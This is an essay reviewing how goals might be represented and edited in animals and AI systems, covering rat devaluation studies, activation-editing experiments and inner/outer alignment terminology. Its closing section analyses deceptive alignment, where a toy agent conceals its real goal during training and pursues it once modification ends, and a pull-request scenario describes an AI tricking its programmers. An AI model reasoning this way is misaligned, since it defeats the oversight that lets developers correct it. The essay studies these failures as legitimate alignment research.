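These rats had not practised for long. They had earned 100 rewards, half of them for one press each and half for about nine presses each (Nelson, 2006, *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*). In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500, all at one press per reward. Half the rats in each group then acquired an aversion to the food. The table compares these rats with the rest.

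| Rewards earned in training | Pressing when the lever produced nothing | Pressing when the lever produced the food again |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Less than controls | Less than controls |
| 500 | About the same as controls | Less than controls |

The last column shows that the overtrained rats did dislike the food, even though they kept pressing for it until it arrived. Changing the value of the outcome redirected only the rats with little training.

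Repetition is only part of the explanation. In another experiment Nelson describes, rats earned 50 rewards at one press each and 50 more at about nine presses each, so they made about 500 presses for only 100 rewards. Rats trained over two days still adjusted to the spoiled food, but rats trained over ten days did not. Adams also found a habit in rats that had received many free deliveries of the food but had earned relatively few rewards.

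Whether a habit forms also seems to depend on how predictable the reward is. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that rats can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses if they press freely for long sessions. When the lever worked only during 30-second tones, rats were still sensitive to the food's value after about 1,054 rewarded presses. Only half of those tones brought any food, and when every tone did, the rats formed a habit. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once they can reliably predict the result.

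Some laboratories have not found the effect of overtraining. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to perform several actions for different rewards, and the rats stayed sensitive to devaluation however much they practised. Rats whose food has been devalued also usually press less but don't stop altogether. In *Lecture 02*, Butterfill (2022) infers that a goal-directed process and a habitual one can control the same action at once, although an incomplete aversion to the food would also explain some of the remaining presses.

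Experiments on the brain give better evidence that habit and goal-directed behaviour are separate processes. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, kept adjusting their behaviour to the value of the food even after training that normally produces a habit. Damage to part of the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum made rats insensitive to the food's value. In overtrained rats, switching off a region of the frontal cortex restored goal-directed behaviour, so the habit must have suppressed the rats' knowledge about the food without erasing it. Bouton draws the same conclusion from experiments in which a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward restored goal-directed behaviour.

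### Checking that the value has really changed

Studies in humans show that the results of such a test can be hard to replicate. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues found that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people with one day's practice cut back. Three later studies failed to replicate this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits: Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction* found no effect of extensive training on people's sensitivity to devaluation.

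In two of the failed replications, most participants ignored the devaluation even after a single day of training. The investigators interpreted this as a sign that the task produced habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the food with money and devalued one outcome by making participants lose money when they obtained it. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit than one, and most people adjusted their behaviour after the devaluation. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

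A failure to redirect behaviour has at least two possible explanations. The behaviour may not depend on the goal, or the experimenter may not have changed the goal. Adams could rule out the second explanation because the overtrained rats pressed less once the food reappeared. Many experiments on neural networks have no equivalent check.

It is also debatable whether devaluation changes what a rat wants or only what it believes. The rat might come to treat sugar as a sign of coming sickness, which would change its world model but not its dislike of sickness. Or the sugar itself might become disgusting, which the rat would discover by tasting it again. In earlier experiments, Balleine and Dickinson found that one bout of sickness reduced lever pressing only in rats that had since tasted the sugar again, but Rescorla found a reduction even in rats that hadn't.

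Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suggest a reason for the disagreement. Their rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. After one bout of sickness, the rats performed the second action less, even if they had not tasted the sugar again. They performed the first action less only after tasting it again. So the value of sugar seems to affect the two actions by different routes, not through a single setting.

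### Retargeting the search

A model that kept its goal in one accessible place would be much easier to align. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes to "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the model's internal concept of whatever they want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. They would then find the process inside the model that searches for plans, and point it at that concept.

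The proposal assumes two things about the inside of a trained model. The first is that the model has a suitable concept. Wentworth expects this if some version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis* is true. The hypothesis holds that very different minds tend to form the same concepts of the world, such as trees, which is his example. The second assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search process that will work towards whatever target it receives.

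Wentworth thinks researchers would probably have to compose the target from the model's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and might have to keep retargeting the search during training, while the search was only half formed. He would not want to try retargeting on a superintelligence, because people would still have to choose the right target and a slightly wrong one could be disastrous. But if retargeting worked, the model would pursue exactly the target people chose.

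The main objection in the comments on Wentworth's essay is that an efficient search is partly built around its goal. One commenter discusses A\*, a standard route-finding method. It ranks each square it might explore by the steps needed to reach it plus an estimate of the steps from there to the target. The target therefore appears in both the estimate and the test for having arrived.

Suppose an agent on a large open grid has a target four squares to the east, and somebody moves the target to four squares north of the agent. If both the test and the estimate change, the search explores four squares before it arrives. If only the test changes, the old estimate keeps directing the search east. The new target has a score of 12, because it takes 4 steps to reach and lies 8 steps from the old target. The search still finds it, but only after exploring all 53 squares with lower scores.

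A defender of the proposal replied that a system can generate such estimates automatically. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which can serve as an estimate for any target. Another commenter doubted that this extends to harder problems. The chess engine Stockfish gets much of its speed from rules for judging who is likely to win, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless to an engine whose goal was to have as many pawns as possible. If the model's skill depends mostly on such specialised aids, retargeting its search would give it a new goal but little ability to pursue it.

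A system may also run many searches, since a planner often breaks a problem into parts and searches for a solution to each. The defender answered that researchers could retarget only the outermost search and let it set its own subgoals. Researchers would then need to know which search is outermost, and some systems may not have one.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

An early attempt at this kind of editing used a small network that navigates mazes. Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiment, had trained it on mazes where cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that led it to the cheese.

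A maze-solving network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. If these channels guide the network towards the cheese, replacing their values with those from a maze where the cheese is somewhere else should change the route, but using values from a maze where it is in the same place should not. Across 200 mazes, values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the network's preferred move at the fork between the cheese and the corner in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for values from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

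The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding spot instead of the real cheese. In mazes without cheese, the average probability per step of taking the direct route to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These figures are probabilities per step, not success rates. At 0.647, the chance of following a ten-step route exactly is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, and at 0.695 it is about 2.6%, though the network might still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the usual path to the top right were harder to steer towards. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

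Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the channels could equally be part of the network's world model, since the edited network goes to a new place as if the cheese were there. To show that the goal itself had changed, researchers would have to make the network seek a different object, or stop seeking cheese it could still locate.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later paper, studies an agent trained to collect several kinds of object. It reports that the agent chooses its next target mainly by *spatial gating*, in which strongly negative activations cover regions of interest and become more positive as the agent collects objects. The researchers did not find a specialised channel for each choice, so they had no single representation of the current target to edit.

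### A planned rhyme and a goal square

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar edit to the rhymes that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before it began the second line, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they also added a "green" feature, it wrote a line that led up to "green", although this doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

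The rhyme experiment comes closer to passing the test than the maze does. After the edit, the model wrote a different line that made sense of the new ending, rather than just putting the new word at the end of the old line. It could still compose sentences, now toward a different target, though that target lasted for only one line of verse.

Arghal and colleagues had less success with the grid agent built on GPT-OSS-20B. Their probes identified the goal square 83–99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but often mislabelled neighbouring squares as the goal. The researchers then tried activation patching between pairs of small grids that differed in the position of either the goal or the agent, so that no move was right in both.

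Patching a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, which covered three layers and included both the text of the grid and the places where the researchers' probes had worked. The move changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once. In 144 control runs, where the right move was the same in both grids, patching never changed the agent's move.

The success of editing every layer is hard to interpret, because replacing all the activations for the grid's text is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and replacing all of them just before the action may insert a decision the model has already made. The failures at single layers are also ambiguous. The model might not use the information the probes found, or copies in other layers might outweigh the edited one. Arghal and colleagues favour the view that the information is spread across layers.

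The table sets out what each of these edits changed and what it left alone.

| System | What the edit changed | What stayed the same | How often behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | Where the cheese seemed to be | Its tendencies to seek cheese and the corner | 40% of forks, against 11% for the control |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The word at the end of one line | The task of completing the poem | 70% of 25 poems |
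| GPT-OSS-20B | Where the agent or the goal square seemed to be | The instruction to reach the goal square | 0 of 456 at one layer, always at all layers |

None of these edits changed a final goal. The rhyme was a subgoal, and the other two edits changed a location. Changing the text is an easier way to change the grid agent's destination. When Arghal and colleagues swapped the starting square with the goal square, the agent's accuracy and success rate did not change significantly across 300 pairs of grids. People do something similar whenever they give a language model a new task, and its skills carry over to that task.

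This is good evidence that a language model's optimiser can serve many targets, but it leaves open whether the model pursues them because of a more lasting goal. A model that does whatever the prompt asks might have a final goal of obeying prompts. Alternatively, it might be seeking a grader's approval, or it might have no final goal and merely continue each text plausibly. Rewriting the prompt would redirect the model in all three cases.

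### The case against a separate goal

Several critics think that researchers have not found a separate final goal because trained systems seldom have one. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *clean* from *messy* goal-directedness. A clean system has something like a general engine for achieving goals and a distinct specification of what to achieve, while a messy system's goals are mixed in with habits, rules of thumb and local drives. The messy system may still pursue things competently, but it has no separate specification that someone could swap.

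*Shard theory*, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022, explains how a messy system might arise. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, in the circumstances where they were active. A baby who drinks some juice and enjoys it becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is in view. Later, as the child learns to plan, the same influence shapes those plans, and the child starts asking for juice from another room. Turner and Pope call such an influence a *shard*. A person has many shards, each active only in some situations.

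The maze network fits this description fairly well. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting the cheese would be wrong 28.6% of the time. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict the choice with 82.4% accuracy, which removes more than a third of those errors. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. Seeing cheese nearby seems to activate the network's drive to get it, even where walls make the route long.

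However, a choice that depends on circumstances doesn't require several goals. Someone with a single utility function that values both cake and rest will cross the road for cake but won't cross the city for it. The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain with a single utility function, because the network has to walk round the walls. But a network that misjudged the length of its routes would show the same effect.

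The grid agent's attraction to keys would presumably also remain if the instruction changed, because wanting keys was never part of the instruction. Arghal and colleagues built grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of its runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without the key.

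In their 2024 essay *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against *goal realism*, the view that a system's goals are real things inside it that are distinct from its behaviour and can explain that behaviour. They prefer a reductionist view, in which talk of goals is a convenient summary of patterns in what a system does. They also argue that a "goal slot" would be inefficient, because a system that could pursue any goal placed in the slot would need abilities that its actual goals never require, and training would not reward those abilities.

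Outcome devaluation is a problem for the reductionist. A rat trained with 100 rewards and a rat trained with 500 may press the same lever for the same food, yet only one of them will stop when the food is spoiled. A summary of their behaviour in training would not reveal this difference, but the hypothesis that one of them represents the food predicts it. A reductionist can reply that the rats always differed in what they would do if the food were spoiled, and that this is still a fact about behaviour. This reply seems fair, but it makes the dispute less important in practice. Anyone who wants to know what a rat will do in a new situation has to find out how its behaviour depends on the food, whether or not they say the rat has a real goal.

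Their argument about cost is harder to answer. It resembles the Stockfish objection, and the rat experiments give it some support. They suggest that a system can have separable goals without having a single place for them. The behaviour of a rat that has learned to value one food depends on a represented outcome, but an experimenter can't replace that outcome with any goal they choose.

### Human goals

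Humans are an obvious test case because they are very capable and their goals look messy. In 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist argued against assuming that an advanced AI would be a *wrapper-mind*, a mind in which all thinking serves a fixed goal that lies outside that thinking. People don't seem to work this way. They can reconsider and change any of their aims, and no outermost goal appears to stay fixed while they do. Benson-Tilsen's doubts about whether his terms apply to people fit this view.

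Participants in the discussion of Wentworth's proposal disagreed about whether someone with full knowledge of an adult's brain and the ability to edit it could retarget its search. The defender thought so, since people already take on almost arbitrary tasks. One person's job, for example, had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and thinking up jokes for April Fools' Day. But the defender also believed that people seldom use this ability and mostly rely on what they have already worked out. On this view, someone with one target wired in would pursue it single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal human.

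A critic asked what would happen to the part of the person that normally decides which task to take on. Replacing it with a fixed goal would change what the person did, and might also make them less competent if good judgement about what to do next depends on weighing many concerns. Being able to take on a new task shows that a person's planning is flexible, but not that their deepest aims are stored in one place.

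### Whether competence tidies goals up

Defenders of separable goals can accept that present systems are messy and still expect more capable ones to be tidier, because conflicting drives waste effort. Suppose a household robot has one habit of putting the chairs on the table so that it can mop and another of setting them down for meals. If seeing a chair in the wrong place for either habit triggers that habit, the robot will move chairs all day. A robot that could reflect on this would see that neither habit was achieving its purpose and work out a compromise, such as mopping after dinner. Resolving many such conflicts might give the robot one consistent set of priorities, which it could write down and consult.

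The last step is doubtful, because consistent priorities in a system's behaviour don't show that its machinery contains a separate goal representation. The robot's compromise could consist of small changes to both habits, with nothing stored anywhere else. Similarly, people who have sorted out their priorities don't necessarily have a new part of the brain that stores them. But a system that can redesign itself or build successors has a better reason to write its goals down separately, because it needs a way to check that the new version still pursues them.

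Tests of language models give mixed support to the idea that more competent systems are more consistent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that a single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) found that models' mistakes became less consistent the longer they reasoned or acted, and that in several settings larger models were less consistent than smaller ones. The first study tested stated preferences and the second tested performance on tasks, and stating a preference is much easier than acting on it over a long task.

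The experiments on o3 are somewhat more relevant, because the model's increasing sensitivity to what graders want seems to depend on one shared consideration rather than many separate habits. But the researchers changed only the model's beliefs, and nobody showed that its concern with graders was a distinct part that they could replace.

The experiments with rats suggest that practice can also have the opposite effect. A rat first presses the lever to get the food but, as pressing becomes routine, stops taking the food's value into account. Animals that have to choose among several actions and rewards, or that can't be sure of getting a reward, tend to keep taking its value into account. If networks are similar, training on one predictable task would make goals harder to separate from the skills that serve them, while training on varied and uncertain tasks would keep them separable. Researchers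 could test this by making the same kind of edit to versions of a model saved at different stages of training. If the model's goals are becoming more separable, a smaller edit should redirect more of its behaviour in later versions without making it less competent.

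## Locating a misalignment

When a system pursues the wrong outcome, editing its goal representation will help only if the fault is there. The fault may instead be in the world model, the optimiser or the instructions people gave. Authors also divide such systems differently, so a term from one vocabulary may have no equivalent in another.

According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind distinguish an *ideal specification* (what the designers want), a *design specification* (the blueprint they use to build the system) and a *revealed specification* (how the system behaves). *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies and what the system does.

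The table matches terms from five vocabularies to the parts of a goal-directed system. A dash means the vocabulary has no separate term for that part, and an asterisk marks a term that fits only loosely.

| Vocabulary | Target | Goal representation | What makes it count as a goal | Optimiser | Goal-making process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Behavioural objective* | Mesa-objective | — | Mesa-optimiser | Base optimiser, using the base objective |
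| Benson-Tilsen | — | Telopheme* | Telophore* | — | Telotect* |
| Flint | Target set | — | — | — | — |
| Target states and success metrics | Target state | Success metric* | — | Action | Learning |
| DeepMind's specifications | Revealed specification* | — | — | — | Design specification* |

The ideal specification is not in the table because it describes what people want from a system, which may not be what the system aims at. The design specification isn't a goal representation, though the two are easy to confuse because both specify an outcome. Designers use the design specification to build or train the system, and the finished system need not contain it. The revealed specification isn't a goal representation either. Rohin Shah notes in *Pop quiz* (2023) that it describes behaviour, whereas a mesa-objective is part of a system's structure.

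Success metrics also don't correspond to base objectives. In the analogy with evolution, reproductive fitness is the base objective, but *Two notions of a goal* argues that evolution produced people with a success metric of their own, the brain's common currency of value. The paper therefore rejects calling reproductive fitness the success metric and sex with contraception the target state.

Flint's row is nearly empty because he doesn't assume that a system has a separable optimiser, but *The ground of optimization* does consider how far an optimiser can be separated from what it optimises. The separation is easy with a robot that moves a vase, and changing a few of the robot's memory registers would make it take the vase somewhere else. Changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

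### A box at the wrong dock

Suppose a worker wants a warehouse robot to take a box from the north door to dock 3, but the robot takes it to dock 5. The worker may have typed 5 by mistake. The worker may have typed 3, but the software stored it as 5. The robot's map may have the labels for docks 3 and 5 swapped. The route planner may miss the turning for dock 3 when the robot starts from the north door, and send the robot on to dock 5. Or the correct dock may always have had a red light above it during training, so the robot learned to go to the red light, which is now above dock 5.

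The table shows where the robot would go in five tests if it had only one of these faults. Each test repeats the original delivery with one change.

| Test | Wrong order typed | Order stored wrongly | Map labels swapped | Planner misses the turning | Robot follows the red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 3 and check the screen | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Write 3 directly into the robot's memory | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
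| Type 3 after correcting the map | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Type 3 and start from the south door | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Type 3 and move the red light to dock 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Typing 3 again solves the problem if the worker made a slip. If the robot still goes to dock 5, each of the other tests will change the robot's destination for only one of the remaining faults. Some faults are easier to find by inspection. The robot's log may show that the worker typed 3 and the software stored 5, and a robot with swapped labels will report that it has arrived at dock 3 when it reaches dock 5.

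If an order is mistyped, the fault is in the instructions and the robot is working properly. If the robot stores the order wrongly, the fault is in its goal representation. Swapped labels are a fault in its world model, and the missed turning is a fault in its optimiser. The robot's attraction to red lights came from its training.

Even after the last test, the fault could be in the robot's goal or in its beliefs. The robot may want to reach the red light, or it may want to reach the ordered dock and believe that the light marks it. To find out, an engineer could teach the robot to read the numbers painted on the docks and make sure it understood that the lights were unreliable. The robot would then look for dock 3 if it had only a false belief, but would still go to the light if that was its goal.

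Two faults can also cancel each other out, as when a dial set too low made up for the thermostat's faulty sensor. In a related case, Hubinger and colleagues call a trained system *suboptimality-aligned* if it has the wrong objective but behaves well because of some error or limitation. Making such a system more competent could make its behaviour worse.

These tests are simple because engineers built the robot's order memory, map and planner as separate parts and know how each one works. A trained network may not have such clearly separated parts.

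### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem of giving a trained system the right goal into two parts. *Outer alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between what the programmers want and the base objective. *Inner alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. This second gap is one cause of what Leike and colleagues called the *reward-result gap* in 2018, the difference between the reward used in training and the reward that would best explain the system's behaviour.

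Suppose the warehouse robot searches for routes to red lights. If the programmers rewarded it for reaching any dock with a red light, the base objective was wrong and the failure is outer. If they rewarded it for reaching the ordered dock, the base objective was right and the failure is inner. Failures caused by a mistyped order, swapped labels or a planner that misses a turning are neither outer nor inner.

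Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its capabilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. DeepMind (2022) stresses that this can happen even if the specification was correct. Many researchers treat specification gaming as a failure of outer alignment and goal misgeneralisation as a failure of inner alignment.

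The warehouse example also shows a problem with this division. The ordered dock always had the only red light during training, so both reward formulas gave the same reward for every delivery. With the same starting parameters and random choices, the two formulas would have produced identical robots. The division would still class one robot's failure as outer and the other's as inner, even though both would need the same repair. A commenter on *Pop quiz* made the general point that rewards for situations that never arose in training can't have influenced the trained model, so classifying the model's failures by those rewards makes little sense.

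The two gaps can also cancel out. Programmers might mistakenly reward a robot for reaching red lights, but the robot might instead learn to go to the dock it is ordered to. It would then do what they wanted, even though its objective did not match the base objective. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) therefore counts a failure as inner only if the resulting behaviour is undesirable.

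Alex Turner objects to the strategy behind the division between outer and inner alignment. Developers following this strategy capture what they want in a loss function, train a system with it, and try to make the system care only about optimising that function. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises Turner's argument that each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If a flawed reward can produce a robot that obeys orders, developers may not need a perfect reward or a robot that cares about it.

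### The same failure in two classes

To test how consistently researchers use the terms, Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify two imaginary failures. In one, developers train an AI system to write *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program's code. During training, programmers judge each request correctly, and the system earns a reward when they accept, or *merge*, a useful one. After deployment, the system builds farms where people are forced to spend all day merging useless changes.

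The second scenario is the same, except that the system noticed it was in training and wrote useful requests to trick people into thinking it was helpful, while already planning to build the farms. Most of the researchers called the first failure outer, and almost all called the second inner. But the second scenario only adds information to the first, so the first should have been called either inner or ambiguous. Shah adds that people quickly changed their minds when they discussed it, so the result may show only that their first intuitions were confused.

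To classify the failure by objectives, somebody has to say what the design objective was. The failure is inner if the objective was to write requests that implement a feature well in a programmer's judgement, because the farms don't achieve that. It is outer if the objective was to maximise the chance that a programmer merges the request, which the farms do very well. Both objectives fit all the rewards the system received. Simple games mostly avoid this problem because a program calculates the reward, so people can agree on what it would have been in a new situation. Shah accepts that the boat race is clearly an outer failure and CoinRun an inner one, if one wants to use those words.

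Another approach asks whether the feedback during training was good. If it was bad, the failure is outer, and if it was good but the system generalised badly, the failure is inner. This has the practical advantage of suggesting a repair, which is better feedback in one case and more varied training in the other. However, the classification depends on what "good feedback" means:

| Good feedback rewards | Farms, motives unknown | Farms, after deliberate deception |
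|---|---|---|
| Useful pull requests | Inner | Inner |
| Useful pull requests written for the right reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

Under the stricter definition, the programmers gave bad feedback whenever they rewarded a useful request that the system had written to deceive them. To avoid this, they would have had to examine the system's reasons for making the request. Ngo similarly accepts that more failures will count as outer if developers learn to reward or penalise a network's internal activations. He thinks converting inner failures into more visible outer ones would be a useful step towards fixing them.

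*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* explains why people may disagree about what the reward should cover. Developers might accept that they need to specify that kidnapping is wrong for a very general AI system, but with a narrow one they feel that they shouldn't have to mention kidnapping or provide training data about it, and that training should handle it. The essay recommends deciding explicitly what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for.

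The evolutionary analogy doesn't settle the dispute. *Levels of goals and alignment* uses contraception as an example of inner misalignment, because people pursue sex without having children. *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* classifies contraception as an outer failure and masturbation as an inner one. It holds that if the outer optimiser successfully optimises, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is outer. Contraception fits that description because modern contraceptives did not exist in the environment where human desires evolved, whereas masturbation presumably did.

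One could avoid some of these disputes by asking what mainly caused a failure. Ngo suggests considering how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent it. For example, if a supervisor had wrongly approved 12 of 1,000 deliveries, and correcting those 12 would have made the robot behave well, the failure would clearly be outer misalignment. If even large changes to the rewards would not have helped, it would be inner misalignment. Shah thinks this is an improvement but hard to make precise, because a failure often has several causes.

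Shah therefore recommends using the distinction to plan how to build a system, not to classify failures. Developers would decide what counts as good feedback, create a process that provides it, and then look for new situations where the system would behave badly and fix the problems they find. This seems right, since a plan only needs to divide the work. For finding faults, Demski offers a more useful standard in *Refactoring alignment attempt 2* (2021), which is to divide the problem so that each piece concerns a single part of the system, or at most a few. The warehouse tests meet this standard, but an inner failure could involve the training data, the training algorithm, the network's structure and its initial parameters.

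### Objective and capability robustness

Many systems may have no mesa-objective. If the warehouse robot follows red lights by habit and never searches for routes, the definition of inner alignment doesn't apply to it. Some writers still call such behaviour "inner misalignment", while others reserve the term for mesa-optimisers.

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Evan Hubinger tried to distinguish the ways alignment can fail. An agent is *impact-aligned* if it does nothing that people would judge to be bad or dangerous. It is *intent-aligned* if it would be impact-aligned when pursuing its behavioural objective perfectly. It is *objective-robust* if pursuing that objective perfectly would also be in line with the base objective, and *capability-robust* if it performs well on its behavioural objective in new conditions. An objective is *outer-aligned* if every model that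 optimised it perfectly, with infinite data, would be intent-aligned.

The terms fit together as follows:

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

For a mesa-optimiser, inner alignment ensures objective robustness. A robot that follows red lights by habit isn't a mesa-optimiser, so it can't fail at inner alignment, but it does fail at objective robustness. Training a system to maximise the number of paperclips is an outer alignment failure, because the objective would be bad even with unlimited data.

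Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, who worked on the CoinRun experiments, also preferred "objective robustness" for what they found, because they had no evidence that their agent was a mesa-optimiser. But they doubted that one can cleanly separate objectives from capabilities by behaviour alone. For example, the warehouse robot with swapped labels takes boxes to dock 5 whenever it receives an order for dock 3. If observers assume that the robot makes no mistakes, they will infer that it aims to do this and always succeeds. If they allow for mistakes, they may infer that it aims to obey orders but has a bad map. They need to know what counts as a mistake before they can say which kind of robustness has failed.

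Demski's *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) suggests defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective instead, and calls the ability to achieve that objective *inner robustness*. This definition works well for the robot with swapped labels, because someone can read its stored order for dock 3 and conclude that the goal is right and the map is wrong. It doesn't help with a system that has no mesa-objective.

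A reviewer of Hubinger's scheme asked how to classify an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous system. The researcher seems intent-aligned, so the disaster must come from a lack of capability robustness. But the reviewer could not say which capability was missing, since the researcher might be excellent at building AI systems. Hubinger's definition of "performing well" doesn't specify how much the researcher should have been able to foresee.

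Koch and Langosco describe an alternative that Shah favours, in which an objective is outer-aligned if it produces the desired behaviour on the training data. The remaining problem is making the system behave acceptably elsewhere. They treat failures as a spectrum, from systems that become incompetent in new conditions to systems that competently pursue the wrong thing. The table shows which failures are hard to classify in each scheme.

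| Basis of the scheme | Failures that are hard to classify |
|---|---|
| Intended goal, base objective and mesa-objective | Habits without search, false beliefs and planning errors |
| What the original reward would be in new conditions | Tampering with the reward, and cases where nobody can say what the reward would have been |
| Whether feedback in training was good | Failures that a little bad feedback and poor generalisation caused together |
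| Objective and capability robustness | Harm through ignorance, and consistent errors that look like goals |
| Behaviour in training and behaviour elsewhere | Catastrophes during training |

Shah has an answer to the last problem. If a system tries to cause a catastrophe before its training ends, one can treat everything before it starts to carry out its plan as training and everything after as deployment. The boundary then depends on when the failure happened, not on what the developers intended.

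All five schemes also treat the designers' wishes as given. *Levels of goals and alignment* adds another gap, between what people currently want and what they would want after long reflection. An AI system perfectly aligned with a slave-owning society might run its plantations efficiently. Inspecting the system would not reveal the fault, which would be in the values of the people it served.

### An agent that waits

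*Deceptive alignment* is especially hard to locate because the system behaves correctly throughout training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that starts in the bottom-left corner of a 3-by-3 grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. The agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as possible.

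The agent goes through two training episodes, then three deployment episodes. If the agent goes to B during training, the training process replaces its objective with the base objective, and it goes to A from then on. After the second episode, nothing can change its objective. The agent knows all this.

| Strategy | Training episodes | Deployment episodes | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B immediately | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
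| Wait for one episode | A, B | A, A, A | 1 |
| Wait until training ends | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

Waiting is better according to the objective the agent already has. More generally, if there are *n* deployment episodes, the agent reaches B *n* times by waiting and once by revealing its goal early, so waiting is better whenever *n* is greater than 1. The number of training episodes doesn't affect this comparison, though longer training might give the agent more chances to make a mistake.

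Hubinger and colleagues argue that deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The agent must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its parameters, or it would gain nothing by protecting that objective. It must know that training is selecting it for a base objective and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end. This expectation can be wrong, so an agent could reveal its goal because it wrongly believed training was over.

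An agent that can't tell which episode it is in might still gamble. Suppose it goes to B with probability *p* in every episode for as long as it keeps its original objective. It scores one visit if it goes to B in the first episode, which has probability *p*, or if it waits once and then goes to B, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). With probability (1 − *p*)² it reaches deployment unchanged and makes an average of 3*p* visits there. The expected total is

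*p* + *p*(1 − *p*) + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = 5*p* − 7*p*² + 3*p*³

This is highest at *p* = 5/9 (about 0.56), which gives 1.13 visits. (Hubinger and colleagues give a probability of about 0.61, but the rules described here lead to 5/9.) An agent that always goes to B scores 1, so gambling adds only about 0.13. Hiding the difference between training and deployment would remove most, but not all, of the advantage of waiting in this example.

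The waiting agent has to know the base objective accurately to deceive researchers. If it thought that training rewarded B, it would go to B in the first episode and lose its objective. Finding a perfect description of the base objective inside the agent therefore wouldn't show that it was aligned, because both a deceptive agent and one that really wanted to reach A could contain that description.

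Evidence that the agent is trying to learn about the base objective wouldn't settle the question either. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an agent that met the three conditions would have a reason to study the base objective even if its own objective were already right, since it would want to know whether training would change its own objective.

An experimenter could learn more by changing what the agent believes. In the table, the experimenter first convinces the agent that training now rewards reaching corner C, at the bottom right, and later that training has ended. All four agents went to A in the original training episodes.

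| What the agent ultimately wants | During training, when it believes that C earns reward | When it believes that training has ended |
|---|---|---|
| A in the present episode | A | A |
| A in as many episodes as possible | C | A |
| Whatever training rewards | C | C |
| B in as many episodes as possible | C | B |

Changing an agent's beliefs about the reward doesn't distinguish the last three agents. Even the agent that wants A in as many episodes as possible goes to C, because otherwise it would lose its objective. The experiments on o3 resemble this first test, so they could not show whether the model valued a grader's approval for its own sake.

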